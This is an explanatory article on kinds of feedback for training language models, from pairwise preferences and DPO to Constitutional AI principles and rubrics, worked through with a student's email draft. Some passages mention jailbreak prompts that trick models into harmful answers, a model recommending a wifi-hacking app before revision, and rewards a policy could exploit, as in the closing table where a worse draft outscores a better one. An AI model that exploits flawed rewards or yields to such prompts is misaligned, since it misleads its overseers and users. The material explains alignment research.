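# Fine-grained feedback for training language models, compared with pairwise preferences, principles and prompts

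## Background: four ways to tell a language model what you want

Developers first train large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text. A model that only continues text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on information from people about the answers they want. Users then steer the finished model with their own instructions and corrections. The information people give can be as coarse as a click on the better of two answers or as fine as a rewritten sentence. Most large training pipelines rely mainly on choices between two answers, according to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field, though researchers have tried many richer kinds of feedback.

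### One email, four ways to fix it

Suppose a graduate student asks an assistant to draft an email asking her advisor for comments on a chapter before Thursday's seminar. The draft opens with "I hope this message finds you well", takes two paragraphs to reach the request, and puts the seminar on Friday. She would not send it. Apart from the wrong date, its faults can't be looked up, because the email a person wants depends on their own style, the task and the reader, as Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*.

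She could write a better prompt, which is the text a person gives the model when using it. Hers might now read "under 80 words, ask for the comments in the first sentence, the seminar is on Thursday". The next draft will probably be better. But prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it answers, so next week she must type the request again or keep it as a standing instruction. Standing instructions accumulate and make the prompt longer. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) note in *RLVF* that long prompts full of conditional requests make a model expensive to run, and that it becomes hard to work out which request applies when.

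She could instead write a principle, a general rule that people or models use to judge or revise answers, such as "An email should make its request in the first sentence." Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, class such rules as feedback on hypothetical cases because they apply to answers that no model has yet produced. A developer can use such a rule in training by having a model criticise and compare answers under it, as the AI company Anthropic did in its Constitutional AI method.

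Or the assistant could show her two drafts and ask which she prefers. Her click is a pairwise preference, which researchers also call a binary preference or a comparison. It records that she preferred the second draft to the first, but not her reason, which could be the date, the opening or the length.

Finally, she could work on the draft itself, and here she has several options:

- She marks a span, a stretch of text within the answer, such as the opening pleasantry, and perhaps labels it "filler".
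- She writes a critique, a comment in ordinary language: "Too formal, and the seminar is on Thursday."
- She makes an edit, deleting the first line and changing "Friday" to "Thursday".
- She writes the whole email herself. The result is a demonstration, an answer that a person wrote or approved as an example of what they want.

The 2026 survey calls edits and demonstrations prescriptive, because they supply the improved text, and comments descriptive, because the model still has to work out what the improved text would be. An edit can also produce a demonstration. Once the student has corrected the draft, the finished email can serve as one, and Shaikh and colleagues use edited drafts this way. Unlike the finished email alone, the edit also shows which words she changed.

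### From a click or a rewrite to a change in the model

Any information about desired behaviour counts as a training signal once a developer uses it to change the model's weights. The weights determine how probable each possible answer to a prompt is. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. They write it π(y | x), the probability of answer y given prompt x. For the student's prompt, the stuffy draft currently has a higher probability than the terse one she would send, and training should reverse that.

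Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most direct way to use a demonstration. It adjusts the weights to minimise −log π(y | x), which is zero when the model is certain to give the demonstrated answer and grows as that answer becomes less likely. Because a model writes one token at a time, this number is a sum with one term per token, so every word of the student's email affects the update. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this per-token update with methods that work on whole responses and that, unlike SFT on good examples, also show the model which kinds of answer to avoid.

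A click provides only one judgement, so developers use it indirectly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The best-known recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations, and SFT on about 13,000 prompts produced a starting policy. The contractors also ranked sets of answers for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to score the answer as people would. Finally, the policy answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning shifted the policy toward higher scores.

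Getting from choices to scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for the prompt x, and r(x, y) is the score of an answer. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, where e is the base of natural logarithms. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95 percent. Because people will sometimes prefer the lower-scoring answer, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the formula as suited to noisy or unreliable judges.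 Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer to the same prompt changes no prediction.

Developers fit the reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the data, where y_w is the answer the person chose (the winner) and y_l is the one they rejected (the loser). The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser and large when the loser scores higher.

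Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy that solves the following problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each 𝔼 is an average, the outer one over prompts x from a collection D and the inner one over answers y that the policy generates. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from π_ref, the reference policy, which is normally the SFT model where training began. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures that movement as the average of the logarithm of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own answers. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, and the smaller it is, the further the policy can move from π_ref to raise its score.

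Without the penalty, a reward model that happens to score short emails highly could train the policy to answer everything in one line. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data, and that the penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

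Their own contribution, direct preference optimization or DPO, removes the separate reward model. They start from a known solution to the problem above. The best policy takes the reference policy and scales up the probability of each answer according to its reward:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π* is the best policy and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The constant is very expensive to estimate, because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both drafts of the student's email, and Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between their scores, so it cancels. Putting the remaining expression into the reward-model loss yields a loss on the policy itself:

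$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

D is now a collection of triples, each with a prompt, a winner and a loser. The two fractions compare each answer's probability under the policy in training with its probability at the start. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the winning draft and halved that of the losing one. With β = 1, the formula gives the student's choice a probability of 0.8. With β = 0.1, the same shift gives only 0.53, so the loss stays high and training changes the policy further. Each step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

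These methods are now part of a longer process. Lambert divides the later training of current models into SFT, preference fine-tuning (RLHF and its relatives), and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. No program can check whether the student's email sounds like her, so matters of taste depend on the methods that learn from people.

Written text can also change a model's weights. Stephan and colleagues describe context distillation, in which a model answers many requests with an instruction in the prompt, and SFT then trains it to give the same answers without the instruction. Developers often convert rich feedback into one of the simpler forms, turning an edit into a pair in which the corrected draft is preferred to the original, or a critique into a score. According to the 2026 survey, such conversions discard part of what the person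 supplied. Fine-grained feedback can therefore become coarse before it is used in the loss.

### What "finer" can mean

Granularity is how finely feedback specifies what a person wants. The word covers three separate properties, which need their own names because people often switch between them when arguing about fine-grained feedback.

Location is the part of the answer that the person addresses. Metz and colleagues describe a range from single words to sentences, whole pieces of work, and a model's behaviour in general. Location matters because of credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of an answer led to its good or bad score. In standard RLHF, the reward model gives one score at the final token, so a low score for the student's draft doesn't show whether the fault was in the greeting or the date. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that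 feedback on smaller pieces eases this problem. However, people find such feedback tedious to give, and judging a larger piece lets them see each part in context.

Detail is how much the person specifies about that part. Metz and colleagues measure something close to it by the number of options open to the person. A choice between two drafts carries at most one bit of information. A ranking of four drafts has 24 possible orders, so it carries at most about 4.6 bits, and someone writing freely has practically unlimited options. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that relative judgements come naturally to people but contain less information, while absolute judgements contain more but are harder to collect.

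Scope is the set of cases that the feedback covers. Stephan and colleagues' main example is "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", which should change emails to the boss but not other emails. If a user asks for only a code snippet in reply to Python coding questions, "Write a basic Queue class in Python" is in scope and a question about the Haitian revolution is out of scope. They call a question about good C++ libraries for trees near-scope, because it resembles the in-scope prompts but the model should answer it as before.

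The signals from the email example differ on all three properties.

| Signal | Location | Detail | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anything from one word to the whole answer | As much as the person writes | The current conversation, or all of them if it is a standing instruction |
| Principle | Usually the whole answer, though a rule can name a part | A sentence or so about one quality | Every answer to which the rule applies |
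| Pairwise preference | The whole answer | At most one bit | One prompt |
| Marked span | A phrase or a sentence | A label, such as the type of error | One answer |
| Critique | Whatever the comment mentions | Open-ended, but the model must find the fix | One answer, unless the comment generalises |
| Edit | The words that changed | The exact replacement | One answer |
| Demonstration | The whole answer | A complete text | One prompt |

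Few signals are fine-grained in location, detail and scope at once. The student's own email is as detailed as feedback gets, but it may differ from the draft in forty places without showing which of them she cared about. A thumbs-down on a single sentence is precise in location but has almost no detail. The principle about opening with the request concerns one sentence in an email, but it covers thousands of emails. Pairwise preferences are known for being coarse, and they generally are in location and detail, but a single choice is as narrow in scope as a demonstration. Its location can also be precise, depending on the pair, because if two drafts differ only in their first line, her choice picks out that line.

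Researchers can mean different properties when they call a method fine-grained. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) define their rewards as finer in density, with a score for each segment of the answer (location), and in category, with separate scores for separate kinds of error (detail). Their definition does not include scope, which is the whole problem for Stephan and colleagues.

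Under scope, the table lists the cases that feedback directly addresses, but a trained model will also apply the feedback to other cases, rightly or wrongly. An edit doesn't show how widely it should apply. When the student changes "Friday" to "Thursday", the correction concerns only this seminar. But when she deletes the greeting, she may dislike greetings in all her emails, or only in those to an advisor she sees every day.

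Prompts complicate any ranking, because a person can put anything into one, including a marked-up draft or several finished emails. A demonstration is equally detailed in a prompt or a training set, but the model uses it differently and for a different length of time.

Shaikh and colleagues at Stanford seek feedback "at a finer-grained level than binary preferences, principles, or prompts". They draw on programming by demonstration, older research on getting computers to infer programs from worked examples. They argue that fewer than ten demonstrations can fit a model to one person's task, while the usual training methods need a thousand examples or more. The question is whether finer feedback brings a model closer to what its user wants for the same effort, and if so, whether location, detail or scope is responsible.

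## What a pairwise comparison tells the model

One way to compare a click with a marked sentence or a rewritten email is to count the information in each. The unit is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two outcomes are equally likely. A choice between two drafts carries at most one bit, and less when the outcome is easy to predict. If one outcome has probability p, the information in bits is

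$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A click conveys 1 bit on average when the student is equally likely to choose either draft, but only 0.47 bits when she has a 90% chance of choosing one of them, so a click that rejects an obviously bad draft adds little. If she clicks on the wrong draft one time in four, even an evenly balanced choice conveys only 0.19 bits about which draft she prefers.

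If she instead reads a draft of twenty sentences and points to the one that is wrong, she supplies log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits, assuming each sentence was equally likely to be wrong. If any number of sentences could be wrong and she marks each one good or bad, she can supply up to 20 bits. Five comparisons would also be enough to find a single bad sentence. In the first, she could choose between a version with the first ten sentences rewritten and one with the last ten rewritten, and her choice would show which half contained the error. Each later comparison would narrow the search in the same way. But someone has to build those pairs, and developers usually show people two answers sampled from the model, which differ in many places at once.

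A demonstration carries far more information than a pairwise comparison. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the maximum at about 16 bits per token, because a model such as GPT-4 chooses each token from about 100,000. A well-trained model can already predict much of what comes next, so each token provides only about 3 bits of new information. A 200-token email therefore carries at most 3,200 bits and more realistically about 600, as much as 600 comparisons that each provide a full bit.

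Much of that information, though, is content such as the advisor's name and the subject of the chapter, which doesn't show how the student likes her emails written, whereas her click is entirely about what she prefers. The figures are also upper limits, according to the Oxford essay, since a model may not absorb everything it receives. So counting bits can show that a click carries little information, but finding out how many clicks it takes to match a demonstration requires an experiment, such as the one in which Shaikh and colleagues tested 500 comparisons against four demonstrations.

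### One label for every word

Suppose the assistant offers the student two new drafts. Draft A has the request for comments in its first sentence and is only 60 words long, but it gives the wrong day for the seminar, Friday. Draft B has the right day, but it keeps the original draft's stuffy greeting and slow start. She chooses B because comments that arrive after the seminar are no use to her.

In DPO, her choice moves the weights in this direction:

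$$\beta\,c\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_B\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_A\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the model's weights that raises a quantity fastest, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much this pair counts in DPO. Because log π(y | x) is a sum over tokens, every token of B gets the same multiplier. Training pushes up the probability of both "Thursday" and the greeting, and pushes down that of both "Friday" and A's direct opening. Only the words that the drafts share before they first differ, such as the salutation, cancel out. By choosing B for its correct date, the student also unintentionally favours the opening she dislikes. The same problem arises with a long answer that contains one false sentence. Training reinforces the false sentence if she prefers the answer, and penalises all the good sentences if she rejects it.

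Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares reinforcement learning from a single final score to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns the result but not which moves decided it. Even a visible error may result from an earlier mistake. In one of the lab's examples, a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for melting. When a larger model graded each token, it gave the heaviest penalties to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning and almost none to the wrong final answer, because that answer followed naturally from what came before.

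Grading at that level can greatly reduce the training needed. The lab cites the Qwen3 developers' results on a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score from 55 to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU hours, while token-by-token grading by a larger model raised it from 55 to 74.4 percent in 1,800. The larger model was better at mathematics and gave denser feedback, so the improvement can't be attributed only to locating errors. A person couldn't grade thousands of tokens this way.

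With enough pairs, statistics can partly reveal which features the student cares about. A feature she doesn't care about will turn up about equally often in the drafts she chooses and the drafts she rejects, so its effects will roughly cancel. Suppose that when two drafts differ in their opening, the direct one wins only 60 percent of the time, because other faults often decide the choice. It takes about 100 such pairs for 60 percent to be two standard errors above chance. A company can easily collect that many, but a student with one email to send can't. The problem is worse for long texts. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, considers a single overall verdict sufficient for short tasks but inadequate for long answers, where faults and merits are unevenly distributed.

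### Choosing only among the model's own drafts

A person can compare only the answers they are shown, and in most preference training the model writes those answers. If one draft in a hundred is short and opens with the request, only about one pair in fifty will contain such a draft, and in the other 49 pairs the student picks the better of two emails she wouldn't send.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, calculated how much harder training becomes when attempts are scored only as pass or fail and few pass. Training uses the gradient, which has one component for each weight and shows how changing that weight would affect the average reward. Developers estimate it by averaging over many attempts. A failed attempt has a reward of zero, so it contributes nothing. If ε is the success rate, the average contribution to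 a component shrinks in proportion to ε, but the typical size of the individual contributions shrinks only in proportion to √ε. The ratio of signal to noise in one attempt is therefore at most √ε. Averaging N attempts improves the ratio by a factor of √N, so N must reach about 1/ε before the signal is as large as the noise.

At a success rate of 1 percent, the ratio is at most 0.1, and training needs on the order of 100 attempts to determine even whether a component is positive or negative. At 0.1 percent, it needs on the order of 1,000. A pass-or-fail result that is "fail" 99 times in 100 also carries little information, only 0.08 bits.

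Some training methods get no learning signal from most of the model's attempts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, scores each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that learning stalls when every answer in the group gets the same reward. If 1 percent of answers succeed and each group has eight answers, about 92 percent of groups contain no success.

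The 1/ε result is for sparse pass-or-fail rewards and doesn't directly apply to preference pairs. When two drafts both fail, neither earns a reward, but a person can still say which is better, so comparisons can move a model gradually towards better drafts. The proof also assumes that the model's behaviour stays fixed, which fits only the early stage of training, and fewer attempts are needed as successes become more common. Still, one email in the student's own words can introduce an opening that the model never tries, which a comparison can't do.

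### Noise and hidden differences between people

The Bradley-Terry formula treats mistakes as random slips around a score that everyone shares, and people do slip often. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer 73.9 percent of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6 percent of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers left the "slightly better" judgements out of their tests. The sample was small, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also found a lot of noise. Its estimated error rates for public preference datasets ranged from minor to nearly 50 percent, and a label with a 50 percent chance of being wrong carries no information.

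Disagreement between people is harder to interpret. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied 10,461 comparisons that two crowdworkers and two screened experts had each judged. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 percent of them. On 2,885 comparisons, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent of these. Experts and crowdworkers may want different things, or they may just make mistakes. If ties are set aside, four people with identical tastes who each made a mistake about 18 percent of the time would produce the same figure.

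Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't show why people disagree. Suppose people split evenly between two emails. Everyone may be wavering, half may always want a greeting while the other half never do, or nobody may care but they all had to choose. All three cases produce the same data, but the first calls for averaging, the second for a separate model for each taste, and the third for another question.

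Asking the same people the same question twice separates stable differences in taste from people changing their answers. If tastes are stable, two people will disagree half the time, but each will give the same answer both times. A "no preference" button shows when people are indifferent. Both remedies are simple and make the feedback slightly finer, though the paper tests these results only on synthetic data.

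Indifference may be common. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of research in which people answered survey questions on which they had no opinion. In data where people rated how harmful prompts were, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. However, those people were rating contested values rather than choosing between pairs, and the researchers accept that judgments of clear differences in quality are probably quite stable.

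Stable differences between people cause trouble when training pools everyone's choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is. Its example is a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college, so training teaches the assistant not to mention the grants.

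This can be a bad result. Suppose 80 percent of users lose one point of benefit from reading about the grants, and the other 20 percent gain twenty points. The average user gains 3.2 points, but the answer that mentions grants wins only 20 percent of its comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to such choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it would beat the others, regardless of how much people care. No algorithm can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many it gets. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for DPO.

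Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect in real data from Anthropic. People had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but a reward model trained on all of them wasn't given the criterion behind each choice. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7 percent of these prompts, compared with 25.1 percent for the one trained on all the comparisons. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer and ranked answers by the low end of the range. This cut the figure to 13.4 percent, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

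*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) also shows that a few repeats by each user on the same task are enough to rank models by average benefit. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two models' average benefits. The proof assumes that each repeat is a fresh, independent judgement, which is optimistic because people may remember their last answer. Public platforms rarely collect repeats. Early data from LM Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

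A student who trains an assistant only on her own choices avoids most of this, because nobody else's taste is mixed in. But some context is still hidden from the model. For example, she may want a greeting in an email to a journal editor but not in one to her advisor.

### Why developers use comparisons anyway

Numerical ratings do record how much people care, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to them recovers the average. But people use rating scales very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10 to 81 percent. Their rankings agreed more closely when they compared pairs instead. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on video models, warns that near-equal pairs force arbitrary choices,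 but it also cites a set of video ratings on which agreement was barely better than chance.

Extra detail can even make rankings less accurate. *When Less Is More* (2025) compared plain choices with graded ones, which also recorded how much better the winner was. In simulations with a simple counting method, rankings were more accurate without the grades. In theory, the advantage of discarding them is larger when the signal is weak relative to the noise.

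A click is also quick and requires no writing skill. People can often recognise good work they couldn't produce. For example, the student may be able to pick the more natural of two emails in a language she reads well but writes badly. A model trained on her own attempt would copy her mistakes. Song, Chen and colleagues consider human demonstrations too costly to collect at scale, which is one reason they turned to written critiques.

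Relying on the model's own drafts also has an advantage, because the judgements address mistakes the model actually makes. A model that learns only from someone else's answers may not know how to recover from its own early mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab compares learning this way to watching a chess grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions that a novice rarely reaches.

Above all, comparisons become more reliable when pooled. If each judge picks the better answer 65 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 25 judges will be right about 94 percent of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled choices rank answers correctly by average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Jha found that experts and crowdworkers ranked six models identically despite their disagreements, but this was partly because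 there were so few models. Jha calculates that with ten, switching between the two groups would change the order 86 percent of the time. Pooling suits a developer who is setting the general behaviour of a product with millions of users, but is much less useful for one person who will make only five comparisons.

Researchers still treat comparisons as the standard. Ghafouri and colleagues call RLHF the dominant way to align language models with human values, and *SoliReward* calls pairwise choice the dominant form of annotation. These are descriptions of the field, not counts of any laboratory's data. According to the Oxford essay, laboratories have also done large amounts of reinforcement learning since 2024 on tasks that a program can check. Song's survey describes a shift from human judges to AI ones, which are cheaper but have inconsistencies of their own. When Jha swapped the order of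 the two answers in each pair, three AI judges reversed their verdicts on 24 to 45 percent of the pairs.

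## Training from written principles

An AI judge that replaces a human one needs to be told what makes an answer better, and developers usually do this with written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Constitutional AI*. To make Anthropic's assistant harmless without collecting human labels of harmful answers, they used 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

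### How a principle reaches the weights

The researchers began with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it would assist with almost anything. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. They then asked the model to identify what was harmful in its answer and rewrite it. The revised answer described the hacking as an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers repeated this critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of the principles at random each time. They then used SFT to train a new model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

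Up to this point, the principle affects the weights through complete rewritten answers, and the model trains on every word of them. But the model supplies nearly all the detail, because an instruction to remove harmful content doesn't specify what to write instead. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. Large models did about as well when they rewrote answers without critiquing them first.

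The next stage works like RLHF, except that a model compares the answers to harmful prompts. The newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt. The judge model receives the conversation, both answers and one randomly drawn principle. One such principle is to pick the less harmful answer, the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would give. The probabilities that the judge assigns to the two answers become a preference label. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these labels with 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and then ran reinforcement learning.

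Here the principle reaches the weights only as a coarse preference label. If the judge gives answer A a probability of q, the reward model's loss on the pair is

$$-\,q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)$$

This loss is smallest when σ(Δ) = q. If q is 1, training keeps pushing the two scores apart, but if q is 0.6, it stops at a gap of 0.41. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, it put almost all its probability on one answer. Training on these near-certain labels made the model's own answers extreme. Limiting the judge's probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent worked best. Taken at face value, a 60 percent label carries only about 0.03 bits about which answer is better. The reward model never receives the judge's reasoning or the principle it applied, so it learns a blend of all 16 principles.

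Even so, crowdworkers found models trained from written principles less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels of harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had rewarded evasion. Too much training produced harsh answers and stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. If they had been using human labels, they would probably have had to collect new labels.

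### "Be concise and warm"

Principles have the advantage of being easy to revise and easy to read. Anyone can read 16 principles and object to one of them, but Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of preference labels, even when a company releases them.

Companies have since published much longer documents. In May 2024 OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It intended the document as guidance for the researchers and data labellers who produce its RLHF data. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, much of which explains the reasons for the behaviour it describes. Anthropic said Claude models themselves use the text to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers. Publishing such a document lets readers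 debate it but doesn't show them how closely a trained model follows it.

Suppose the student writes her own principle, "Be concise and warm." Writing it takes a few seconds, and it also applies to future emails. A model using it to revise the stuffy draft would probably cut the two slow paragraphs and replace "I hope this message finds you well" with something friendlier. But the revision might still say the seminar is on Friday, because the principle doesn't address dates.

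The adjectives also need interpreting, since "concise" could mean 80 words or 30. A sentence thanking the advisor for her help with the previous chapter would make the email warmer but longer, and the principle doesn't specify whether warmth or concision matters more. Splitting the principle in two wouldn't resolve the conflict, because a judge that drew one at random for each comparison would favour the longer email under "be warm" and the shorter one under "be concise".

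She may recognise some of what she wants but be unable to describe it. She may find an exclamation mark gushing and a plain "thanks" warm, and discover this only when she sees both. The principle may also be too broad, since she probably doesn't want to send a warm email to a landlord who is keeping her deposit.

A longer list of general rules may not help much. Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles did not significantly affect how harmless the revised answers were, though they expected more principles to make the answers more varied. More recent work has tried to make the criteria more specific.

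### A checklist for every prompt

A rubric is a list of criteria like the ones teachers use to mark essays. In language-model training, each prompt can have its own rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models use reference answers to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The criteria include using the correct formula, recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and explaining why doctors correct the acidosis only partially at first.

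A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

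Rubrics give more detail than comparisons, since seven yes-or-no verdicts can carry up to 7 bits about a single answer. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a developer can use two answers' marks on the same rubric to work out which one wins, but can't tell from the winner alone which criteria it met. However, rubrics usually don't show any more precisely which part of an answer was good or bad. The formula adds the verdicts into one number, and standard reinforcement learning applies that number to the whole answer, so the credit-assignment problem remains.

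In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 health prompts using several signals. They tested it on 1,000 more prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
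| Overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubric added about eight points without a reference answer and about four with one, so part of the benefit came from knowing a good answer. The test also scores answers against rubrics, which favors models trained with rubrics. But rubric training also improved results on a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7 percent relative to training on overall ratings.

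In all three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave a single rating from 1 to 10, so item-by-item scoring doesn't explain the best results. The single rating also did better overall than adding up separate verdicts. Weights made little difference, but fitting the criteria to the prompt did matter. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse because it missed what each question required. "Be concise and warm" would have the same weakness.

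A checklist can also improve ordinary preference pairs. For *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), researchers took 130,000 instructions that people had given chatbots. A large model looked at answers of varying quality to each instruction and listed the ways an answer could fail. A judge then scored two new answers on every item, with help from small programs for checks such as counting letters. The researchers kept the 40 percent of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained on them with DPO, treating the answer with the higher average score as the preferred one.

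The checklist therefore affected the weights only through pairwise preferences, but it made those preferences better. On InFoBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, the score rose from 78.1 to 84.1. When the same judge compared answers without a checklist, the score fell to 76.1. The checklist method improved results on all five benchmarks, whereas conventional reward models helped on some and hurt on others. One reward model did much better than the checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, so the checklists' advantage is clearest when instructions contain many explicit requirements.

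### Scoring higher with a worse email

Suppose a model writes a rubric for the student's email and uses it to grade the two drafts she compared earlier, the direct one with the wrong day (A) and the stuffy one with the right day (B).

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the seminar on Thursday | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Makes the request in the first sentence | 0.7 | Yes | No |
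| Is under 80 words | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Avoids stock pleasantries | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| **Share of total weight** | | **0.70** | **0.30** |

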